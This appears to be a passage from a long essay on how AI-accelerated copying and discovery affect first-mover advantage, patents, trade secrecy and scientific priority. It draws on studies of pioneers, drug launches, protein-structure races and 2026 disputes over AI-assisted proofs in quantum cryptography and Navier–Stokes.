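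AI makes most of the disadvantages of being first worse. It lets followers use more of what a pioneer publishes and sells. AI can't predict whether customers will want a new kind of product, but a firm that can build its own version in weeks can wait to see whether the pioneer's sells. Technology shifts also come more often if research speeds up. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived.

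A pioneer can also be too early. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research on the machines that print circuits onto chips, in which companies that launched a new generation of machine failed when other firms were still struggling to make the masks and light-sensitive coatings it needed. An AI-designed battery could face the same problem if its designers finished years before anyone could supply the materials.

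The pioneer's slowness to adapt is the one disadvantage AI might reduce, because AI can help a firm replace old software. But it won't make managers more willing to launch a product that takes sales from their existing one.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Early studies found that pioneers had an advantage. Many used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. But the database included only businesses that had survived, and 52% of them called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

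Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked instead for accounts written when each market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Old sources can correct modern memories. For example, a 1965 magazine described Howard Johnson's as the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", a phrase that a reader today might take to mean McDonald's.

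Golder and Tellis defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted a pioneer as a failure if it no longer sold in the category under its original brand. They identified pioneers well enough to calculate results in 36 categories.

| Group | Average market share | Failed | Led the market at the time of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in PIMS | 29% | Not counted | Almost half |
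| Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Early leaders in Golder and Tellis | 28% | 8% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%, compared with 10% when failures are included. Leaving out the failures therefore explains about half the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis think the rest is probably because those studies misidentified some pioneers.

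"Early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others go first. Their figures only weakly support that advice, because they picked the early leaders for having already succeeded and the pioneers only for their date of entry. A fair comparison would include every follower, including the many that failed.

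Whether a firm counts as a pioneer depends on how researchers define its market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M sold a copying machine nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider a separate market. Similarly, rentosertib would be a pioneer among drugs that block TNIK but a follower among treatments for lung fibrosis.

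A failed pioneer may still have made money. The market shares date from 1990, more than a century after some of the pioneers entered, so a firm could have earned good profits for years before it sold out or closed. In the 16 postwar categories, the pioneer typically led for five years. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years but less profitable afterwards, because their long-run costs were higher. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon that found no advantage to being first once it excluded research that relied on market share or on several other questionable methods.

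*The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (Huff and Robinson, 1994) comes closest to testing what happens when head starts shrink. It studied surviving brands in 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods. The longer a pioneer had the market to itself, the larger its later advantage in market share. Rivals then slowly reduced that advantage. The second brand to enter needed more than two decades to catch up, and the third and later brands were still behind.

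If the same pattern holds for AI-assisted copying, a firm whose head start shrinks from years to weeks loses both the sales it would have made in that time and part of its later market share. The loss could be smaller where followers have always taken customers easily. But even in money market funds, which rivals can quickly imitate, Lieberman and Montgomery report an average market share of 29.2% for the first entrant, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third.

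### Order of entry in drugs

Drugs offer better evidence than most products because regulators record approval dates and patients with chronic diseases often stay on one medicine for years. They also show how the first firm to market can lose to a later rival. Tagamet, the first of a new class of ulcer drugs, went on sale in the United States in 1977. Its patent covered its own molecule but not others that worked the same way, and a rival drug, Zantac, followed in 1983.

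*The Roles of Marketing, Product Quality, and Price Competition* (Berndt, Bui and colleagues, 1996) explains how Zantac overtook Tagamet despite costing more. Patients took Zantac twice a day, while Tagamet originally had to be taken four times. Zantac's sales representatives stressed Tagamet's side effects, and Zantac's maker won approval to promote the drug for acid reflux almost five years before Tagamet's did. By 1992 Zantac was the world's best-selling prescription drug. Tagamet's maker had introduced a twice-daily version within 18 months, but matching Zantac's convenience was not enough to win back its lead.

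When drugs are equally good, an early start matters more. Stephane Regnier and David Ridley studied 50 drugs launched between 1998 and 2009 that neither American nor French regulators considered a significant improvement on existing ones. Medlyn (2015), in *Why launching a new drug first is key*, reports a peak market share of about 34% for a company that entered two years after the first, even if it spent as much on promotion as the first did.

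Companies will pay a lot to get a drug to market a few months sooner. The FDA gives a voucher to firms that develop treatments for neglected tropical diseases, and the holder can sell it or use it to cut another drug's review from about ten months to six. One voucher sold for $350 million in 2015. Ridley estimates that a voucher adds a couple of percentage points to a drug's peak market share, but the price also reflects earlier sales and perhaps a longer period before generic versions arrive.

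McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* covers more drugs, with 492 launches in 131 classes from 1986 to 2012. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug averaged a market share six percentage points higher than later ones. A lead of a year or less made no meaningful difference, while one of three years or more gave a sizeable advantage. First entrants led their markets in fewer than half of the classes. McKinsey counted only drugs with annual sales above $100 million, so it also leaves out first entrants that sold badly.

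Large companies that launched a drug first won a market share more than ten percentage points above an equal split, but smaller companies that launched first got less than an equal share. Insilico Medicine might therefore gain little from launching rentosertib first unless it finds a large partner or rival TNIK drugs are several years behind.

Head starts in drugs were already shrinking before AI could have had much effect. In a Tufts University study of 40 drug classes, reported by the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the median time between the first approval in a class and the first competitor's fell from 4.7 years in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years in 2005–2011. Most of the competitors must have started development before the first drug was approved. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 73% of the classes in the later period already had a rival in final-stage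 trials at that point. If AI shortens early research for everyone, more companies may enter trials at about the same time, and approvals will bunch together even if no trial gets faster.

But the reward for being first grew as the head start shrank. McKinsey puts the average advantage at five percentage points for launches before 2000 and ten for later ones, and suggests that drugs offering little improvement had become harder to sell. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different drugs, but it does show that halving a head start need not halve its value, since insurers, doctors and regulators also influence what a late entrant can win.

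The first copy of a product can also have an advantage over later copies. Biosimilars are close copies of drugs made in living cells. In the United States, the first biosimilar to enter a market has an advantage of about 9 to 12 percentage points over later ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. It estimates that each point is worth $5 million a year, which makes the advantage worth $45 million to $60 million a year. *Biosimilar competition in European markets of TNF-alpha inhibitors* cites research in which the first biosimilars to enter kept more than 70% of some European markets. Faster copying could therefore hurt slow copiers as well as innovators.

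Being first has some disadvantages. *First to Launch, First to Falter?* (2024) examined decisions by the bodies that judge whether a drug is worth paying for. These bodies rejected 22% of first-in-class drugs, compared with 12% and 18% for two groups of later drugs in the same classes, even though the first-in-class drugs brought greater health benefits.

### How firms protect what they invent

In the 1980s, researchers at Yale and Columbia asked American research managers how well firms in their industries could protect innovations. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

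| Method | New production processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a firm can keep visitors out of its factory but can't stop customers from taking its product apart. Managers rate lead time well above patents as protection for both products and processes.

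Scores for product patents differed greatly by industry, from 6.5 in drugs and 6.1 in organic chemicals to 4.5 in semiconductors, 3.6 in communications equipment and 3.4 in computers. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers thought product patents worked better than every other method. Levin and colleagues explain that a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has more trouble deciding whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way.

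These ratings suggest where faster copying will hurt most. A computer maker that relies on lead time is more exposed than a drug company with a patent on its molecule. Sales and service would still protect firms whose customers need people on site. The survey is a limited guide to the present because it recorded opinions, left out firms without publicly traded securities and covered only manufacturing. It therefore included no standalone software companies, which are now the most exposed to AI-assisted copying.

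Stronger patents wouldn't necessarily produce more innovation. Levin and colleagues point out that a strong patent can stop rivals from improving a key invention. They doubt that semiconductors could have advanced as fast as they did in the 1950s and 1960s if the law had protected each step strongly.

### Patents when rivals have the same AI

Since March 2013 the United States, like nearly every other country, has given a patent to the first inventor to file an application. Before that, an inventor who filed later could win by proving they had invented it first. If two companies use the same AI model and find the same molecule in the same week, a few days can now decide which one gets the patent. They may not know about each other for some time, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing. Publishing a paper before filing can also forfeit a European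 patent, because European law generally doesn't give inventors the one-year grace period that American law allows after they disclose their own work.

A firm could respond by filing for a patent as soon as its AI proposes something, but the application must explain how to make and use the invention. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected patent claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had left other scientists to find most of them by trial and error. An AI system's list of a million promising molecules would be hard to patent for the same reason.

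To be patented, an invention must also not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once inventive AI becomes a standard tool, courts should judge obviousness by what someone with that tool would find. As AI improved, fewer inventions would qualify.

Abbott's conclusion doesn't hold for every invention that AI could have proposed. Courts judge obviousness by what was known at the filing date, so a model released later shouldn't count against an earlier application. If a model suggests 10,000 molecules and one of them works, a chemist still had no good reason to expect that one to work. Abbott's argument is stronger if several ordinary users ask a widely available model for a solution and all get the same one. American courts can already treat near-simultaneous invention by others as evidence that an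 invention was obvious.

Patent offices have said more about who can be an inventor than about obviousness. In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how AI should affect its view of ordinary skill, which it uses to judge obviousness. Its November 2025 guidance on inventorship treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a human to have conceived the invention. European examiners already assume that the skilled person has the normal means for routine work in the field, so they could take AI tools into account without a new rule once most people in a field use them.

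### Secrecy and delayed publication

A firm that doubts it can get a strong patent may keep its discovery secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, design or training data, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Google also used its AI-designed rule for assigning jobs to servers for more than a year before announcing it.

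The Yale ratings help explain this. A training method is a process, and its owner can sell access to the finished model without revealing the method. But secrecy doesn't protect against a rival who finds the same thing independently. If the chance of that is 5% a year, a secret lasts 20 years on average, about as long as a patent, but if AI raises the chance to 50%, the average falls to two years.

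Faster rediscovery should therefore push firms from secrecy towards patents, which can be enforced even against rivals who make the same invention independently. But an invention that rivals soon make themselves is more likely to look obvious, so the patent may fail too. Firms would then have to rely on their head start. That would favour secrecy about very recent work, where a six-month delay matters most, over secrecy meant to last for decades.

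Delayed publication also makes competitors repeat each other's work, including the failures. The firm gains some time, but others in the field can't check or improve its result until it publishes.

### Why shorter head starts can raise or lower investment

A shorter head start earns a firm less profit, which should discourage research. But a firm that makes little money while level with its rivals has a strong reason to get ahead of them. Philippe Aghion and co-authors combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They compared British companies' profit margins with their patents from 1973 to 1994, and found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased.

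In their model, two firms compete, and one can be at most one step ahead. The leader earns π a year and the laggard nothing. When they are level, each earns (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures competition. At Δ = 0.5 they share the leader's profit comfortably, and at Δ = 1 they compete all profit away. The laggard copies the leader at an average rate of h times a year even if it does no research. If research at a rate of n advances a year costs n²/2, and future profits count as much as present ones, level firms choose

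n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

More competition (a higher Δ) makes level firms research harder, because they have more to gain by getting ahead. Faster copying (a higher h) makes them research less, because a lead won't last as long. But copying also brings the firms level again sooner, and only level firms push the technology forward in this model. The values in the table come from the model's equations with π = 0.5 and Δ = 1.

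| Average wait for a copy without research | Share of time the firms are level | Advances per decade | Research spending (no copying = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 17% | 3.4 | 100 |
| Four years | 25% | 3.9 | 73 |
| One year | 56% | 4.6 | 40 |
| Three months | 94% | 2.3 | 6 |

Research spending falls as copying gets faster, but the technology advances fastest when copying takes about a year. Customers could therefore benefit as leads shorten to about a year, even though firms spend less on research. By contrast, when copying takes a year, making competition between level firms tougher by raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 more than doubles research spending and increases advances from 3.3 to 4.6 per decade.

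The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that copying is free and that a leader never pulls two steps ahead. It would describe AI research poorly if being ahead helped a firm get further ahead. The evidence for the curve is mixed. The economist Aamir Hashmi repeated the test with American companies in a 2013 paper and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased.

Firms can also delay entering a market when rivals would follow quickly. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, model two firms that privately investigate whether a new market is worth entering. The first to enter earns all the profit until the other arrives, but the other learns from its entry that the market looks good. When a rival would follow at once, each firm prefers to let the other go first, and entry tends to come too late. Customers who are slow to switch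 can reduce this delay, because they increase the first entrant's reward for taking the risk.

Recent evidence from markets exposed to AI is mixed. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its computing spending in 2026, even though rivals were matching new models within months. This is consistent with firms investing to escape close competition, but it could equally reflect cheap capital or a belief that AI will soon be worth far more. The fall in revenue at Tailwind, the free web-design toolkit, would discourage investment in similar products, but copying did not cause the decline.

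Researchers can now run a better test using software, because AI has made some products much easier to copy than others. They could compare products that have public documentation and tests, like Next.js, with similar products that lack them, before and after AI coding tools became good enough to rebuild a whole program. For each product, they would record how long the first working copy took, how the price changed, how much the owner spent on research and how often it made a real improvement. They would have to include abandoned products, or they would repeat the mistake of the early studies of pioneers. They should also avoid counting patents, since AI makes patent applications easier to write.

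If rivals began copying products sooner and owners of easily copied products cut research spending more than other owners did, shorter leads would be discouraging investment. If those owners spent more and improved their products faster, the wish to escape competition would be having the stronger effect. Lower spending with faster improvement would be harder to interpret, because AI also makes research cheaper. To separate the effect of cheaper research from that of shorter leads, researchers would need to know how much the cost of the same research had fallen for products that were hard to copy.

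## Why science rewards the first discoverer

Most academic scientists cannot sell what they discover, so they compete for credit, which helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. Under the priority rule, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. Unlike a patent, priority gives no right to stop others from using the result. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that recognition for their discoveries was the only property right left to scientists.

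According to *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, scientists earn credit for a discovery in two steps. They disclose it on a definite date, and other scientists then decide whether it is correct and worth building on. The second step often takes longest for the most novel work. Most research on priority concerns the first step and the rivals who may disclose a discovery before them.

### What the rule is for

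The simplest defence of rewarding the first discoverer is that it makes scientists publish. A researcher who doesn't publish a result gets no credit for it, and someone else may claim the credit first. According to Hill and Stein, Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that the second team to publish gets so little credit because it cannot prove that it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper. AI should make this even harder to prove. If a model can rebuild a result within hours of an announcement, a rival who found it independently will need dated records to be believed. This problem came up in the 2026 disputes over AI-assisted mathematics.

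The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a different defence in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that the rule spreads scientists across research programmes in a way that benefits society. Suppose 12 scientists can each choose one of two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of solving the problem and method B a 30% chance, however many people use them. If everyone whose method worked received full credit, all 12 would choose A. If only the first received credit and all 12 used A, each would have a 5% chance of receiving it. One who switched to B would have a 21% chance, assuming either method is equally likely to finish first if both work. Scientists would keep switching until nine used A and three used B, and the chance that someone solves the problem would rise from 60% to 72%.

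This defence treats a second success as worthless, which is reasonable only if the first result is right. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that many published findings are wrong and that the rule discourages scientists from repeating each other's work to check. The rule may also be less fair than it looks. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) point out that credit depends on how news travels through a scientific community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

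Scientists have long complained about the rule's other drawbacks. In the 1820s, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon objected that researchers worked hastily and in isolation for fear of competitors, and wasted effort on experiments others had already done. Darwin thought that naming species after their first discoverer rewarded careless descriptions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) blamed the emphasis on originality for secrecy early in research and for many premature papers meant to establish a claim.

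Few scientists admit to caring about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography says its subject had no interest in priority, a fight over it will probably turn up a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, then about twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a colleague's work "by about six years (or five)".

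### Is multiple discovery the normal case?

Scientists have reason to hurry mainly because others are likely to find the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They thought discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton noted that writers had independently come up with this idea many times over the centuries.

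In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, discoveries that only one person ever made need a special explanation. Brooke, in the London Review of Books, summarises the argument as saying that single discoveries are multiples that somebody forestalled. The physicist Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings that remained unknown after his death, and others made them again. Merton also took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence for his view.

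That claim is hard to disprove. Once a result is public, anyone close to it usually stops, so the historical record shows one discoverer whether there were ten rivals or none. The lists have the opposite weakness. They count loosely similar results as the same, and the more vaguely they describe a discovery, the more people they credit with it. For example, they list both Newton and Leibniz as inventors of calculus, although the two used different concepts and notation.

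In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to use citation data instead of hand-made lists to identify discoveries made more than once. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced the older work they cited most, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. They counted two such papers as versions of one discovery if both had displaced the same older work. The researchers conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples.

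Their own examples show that the objection still applies. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both built on Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s, but Church used a system of functions and Turing an imaginary machine, and computer scientists have used the two for different purposes ever since. Another pair, the 1953 papers on the structure of DNA by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, was hardly independent, because Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's X-ray data. The method can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one co-discoverer cites the other, the index Li and colleagues used can mistake a shared breakthrough for ordinary follow-up work.

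If many scientists each had a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who made it would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer, six or more would turn up only about six times in 10,000. Li and colleagues found far more large groups of scientists making the same discovery than this distribution predicts, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's 264 cases. Something, such as a new instrument or a fashionable problem, must therefore lead scientists to the same results.

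### Races in structural biology

Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where it is much easier to tell whether two results are the same. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two teams working on the same protein should find the same shape. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. If the paper never appears, the database releases the structure after a year. When two teams upload the same protein before either structure is public, neither can have copied the other's finished work, and the database records both even if one team gives up.

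From 1999 to 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of all projects. Hill and Stein counted proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50% similar, and they found effects of about the same size when they required identical sequences. The 5% includes only races in which both teams had finished, so it is a lower limit on how often scientists pursue the same structure.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and Leiden followed a week later. Irvine's paper came out in June in *Science*, and Leiden's in August in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

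Across all the races, scooped papers were about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 21% fewer citations. The loser still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the common description of science as winner-take-all doesn't fit these races. The journal in which a paper appeared accounted for nearly three quarters of the citation gap, so editors have a good deal of control over how much scientists lose by being scooped. PLOS Biology, for example, now considers scooped papers for a time after the rival paper is published.

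The laboratory that published first didn't always get more citations. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the citations, but when the obscure laboratory came first, it received only 46%. Being scooped also did more lasting harm to newcomers than to veterans. Over the next five years, newcomers' other work attracted 34% fewer citations, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

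Winning and losing teams differed systematically. For instance, 28% of winning teams came from a top-50 university, compared with 22% of losing teams. But adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results, which suggests that luck decided many of the races.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine being scooped on a promising project by a paper in *Science*. The table compares the biologists' answers with the full data and with the races most like this scenario, in which the loser was scooped early and one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

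| | What biologists expected | Most similar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 98% | 85% |
| Citations lost if scooped | 59% | 14% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives a rough idea of how much the threat of scooping should matter. The biologists' answers imply that a finished project loses an average of 16% of its citations to scooping, while the most similar cases imply about 1%. Only 9% of those invited replied, and the most worried may have been more likely to reply, but that bias would have to account for a very large gap.

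Teams scooped before they had uploaded anything fared somewhat worse, with a citation gap of 28%. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading. Much of their work was not wasted, because many used the extra time to add more proteins or to study what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

The penalty for coming second may be different in other fields. Economists who study the same question usually use different data and methods, so a second paper on the minimum wage can still be valuable. A second experiment on a protein at least confirms the first. In pure mathematics, a second proof along the same lines adds very little, so the penalty may be larger.

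### Haste and quality

Even an exaggerated fear can change how people work. In the model in Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, a scientist chooses how long to spend on a project, m, to make the following as large as possible:

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

P is the project's potential importance and Q(m) is its quality, which improves with time. π is the chance of finishing first, θ₁ and θ₂ are the first and second teams' shares of the credit, and r measures how much the scientist prefers to get credit sooner. Another month of work raises Q but lowers π. The model predicts that the most important projects will attract the most rivals, and that scientists will therefore rush them most.

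The protein data fit this well, and they allow a fair test because the database scores how precisely each structure matches the experimental evidence. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from facts known before the work began. Proteins near the top of that ranking were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished the high-ranked structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

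Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at government-funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Difficulty should affect these groups as much as other researchers, but the link between importance and poor quality was weaker among them. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks on a project they believed to be competitive. Together these results make a good case that competition lowers quality.

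Later teams usually fix most of the damage, but they generally have to run a whole new experiment. That costs about $120,000 for a typical structure, more than it would have cost for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

Journals could reduce the rush to publish first by giving more credit to papers that report a finding second. In a simulation from *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding priority led scientists to use smaller and less reliable samples, and giving more credit to scooped papers weakened this effect. Making studies harder to start also helped. AI that makes them easier to start would presumably have the opposite effect.

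AI could make work less thorough even if scientists had no rivals. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a scientist who finds a result, improves it for a while and then moves on to the next. Suppose finding a result takes two years, and improving it achieves 63% of its potential value after one year and 86% after two. The scientist gets the most value per year by improving each result for about 18 months, to 78% of its potential value. If AI cuts the search to ten weeks, the best time to stop is after seven months, at 44%. The scientist then produces about two and a half times as much value a year, but each result is less complete. The model gives the opposite result if AI speeds up the improvement instead, so the effect depends largely on which part of the work AI does best.

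### How often discoverers will collide

A scientist who has found something is at risk until it is public. Suppose k rivals are looking for the same result, each finds it at an average rate of q times a year, and writing it up takes w years. The chance that a given rival doesn't find it in that time is e^(−qw). If the rivals work independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − e^(−kqw)

| Rivals | Average time a rival needs | Write-up time | Chance that a rival finds it too |
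|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months | 14% |
| 3 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 68% |
| 3 | 5 weeks | 44 hours | 14% |
| 30 | 10 years | 6 months | 78% |

In the second row, discovery is 100 times faster but writing is only 13 times faster. In the third, writing is also 100 times faster, and the risk is the same as at the start. Faster discovery therefore causes more collisions only if it speeds up more than the work between finding a result and publishing it. The last row shows that AI could have a similar effect without speeding anyone up, if it let ten times as many people attempt the problem.

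Checking is the step most likely to fall behind. Researchers spent nearly four weeks checking the AES attack that Anthropic's model found. In that time, a single rival who needed a week on average to find the attack would have had about a 98% chance of finding it too.

A discoverer can keep priority despite a collision. If everyone takes equally long to write up their work, the first to find a result is also the first to publish it, and the rivals have only duplicated the work. The same formula gives the risk of being scooped if q is the rate at which rivals publish. That risk was 3% in the protein data. If rivals had published ten times as often and journals had taken just as long, it would have been about 25%, close to what the biologists feared. Authors could shorten the wait by posting a paper before a journal accepts it, but 80% of the surveyed biologists said they rarely or never did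 so.

The formula also assumes, as many models of patent races do, that a rival who has searched for years is no closer to a solution than one who started yesterday. Real rivals make progress, so the risk is higher when a problem is close to being solved. The value of k is also usually unknown. Merton pointed out that histories record the scientists who solved a problem but seldom those who tried and failed.

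Rivals who use the same AI model are not independent. Suppose each of three rivals seems to have a 10% chance of solving a problem while the discoverer writes it up. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. But if the discoverer solved the problem with a model that the rivals also use, that success shows the model can solve it. Each rival's chance might then be 80%, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 99%.

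Before anyone has solved a problem, sharing a model can lower the chance that someone will. Three models that each have an independent 50% chance of solving it would together have an 88% chance. Three copies of one model would still have only a 50% chance if they all succeed or fail together. Merton defended duplicated work partly because several independent attempts make success more likely, and Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on scientists trying different methods. Both arguments are weaker if everyone asks the same model what to try.

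Merton also thought that independent discoveries help to confirm a result, but he noted that scientists have sometimes made the same mistake independently. People who use the same AI model are much more likely to make the same mistake, so three matching answers from it may be little better evidence than one.

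## Scientific credit when AI makes discoveries

On a Thursday in late July 2026, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed a new proof in quantum cryptography to a friend who was in a meeting, hearing about another proof of the same result. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two University of California professors, submitted their paper at 10:35 that morning, and that Ragavan submitted one 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither side had seen the other's work. Both had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and credited it with the core ideas.

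### Two proofs from one model

The papers are about unclonable encryption. Anyone who intercepts an ordinary encrypted file can copy it, and two people with copies can both read it if the key leaks. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so it should be possible to hide a message in one so that two separated people can't both read it. Earlier schemes were inefficient, gave weaker protection or relied on extra assumptions.

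The new scheme hides a single bit, a 0 or a 1, in n quantum bits. For each quantum bit, the key names one of three measurements or none at all. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and multiplying the results together gives the message. Two cheats who divide up the quantum state before they learn the key can always both be right half the time, by agreeing on a guess. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that their chance of both being right is at most

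1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, that is 50.05%. Ananth and Sahai's version uses about half as many possible keys, which puts the limit at 50.07%.

Ragavan and Sahai had heard the open question earlier that month, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and failed. This time, the model first proved weak limits and slowly improved them. Ragavan pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and it found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai had used an automated system instead of steering the model by hand, yet Ragavan calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical", apart from one step that the papers prove differently.

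The discoveries were independent in the sense that neither side copied the other. But both sides took the question from the same talk and the main ideas from the same model, so it was hardly a coincidence that they finished at about the same time. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been half expecting it, because everybody has access to ChatGPT. The agreement between the two sides adds little evidence that the proofs are right. The researchers also used AI to translate their main proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and this provides much stronger evidence.

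A team in Lyon had been working on the same kind of scheme since May. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) proved only partial security for the scheme that Ragavan's paper shows to be fully secure. The Lyon team used GPT-5.5 and the free version of Gemini 3.5, mostly to support their own work. The Americans' newer model may explain their stronger result, but they also gave it the whole problem, which the Lyon team did not do with theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

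The AI's idea was not entirely new. Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent, who had helped set out the modern version of the problem in 2019, had published essentially the same construction with colleagues earlier that year, without a full security proof. Broadbent said it felt like having given the result away "on a silver platter".

The three Americans then combined their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which includes a table of who did what. The table credits only people with asking the research question, and lists AI as a contributor to the approach, the proof, the writing and the search for errors. Their method drew partly on a prompt that OpenAI had published with an earlier proof on 9 July. Before the end of July, Broadbent and two colleagues had already extended the result from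 single bits to messages of any length.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The combined paper settled the question of credit amicably. A dispute in September was much less amicable because one of the rivals also owned the model.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A solver can win by proving that this never happens or by finding a case where it does. The official rules allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Euler equations are the same equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Mathematicians saw a blow-up in the Euler equations as a step towards the prize.

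The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, employed by Anthropic, were working on this by extending a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that the method repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and that the slower motion amplifies them until they dominate. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with those Buckmaster has given.

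| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean and start rewriting it for human readers |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its AI agents to work on the open ones |
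| 3 September | Buckmaster tells an OpenAI mathematician that the pair will soon publish work in this area |
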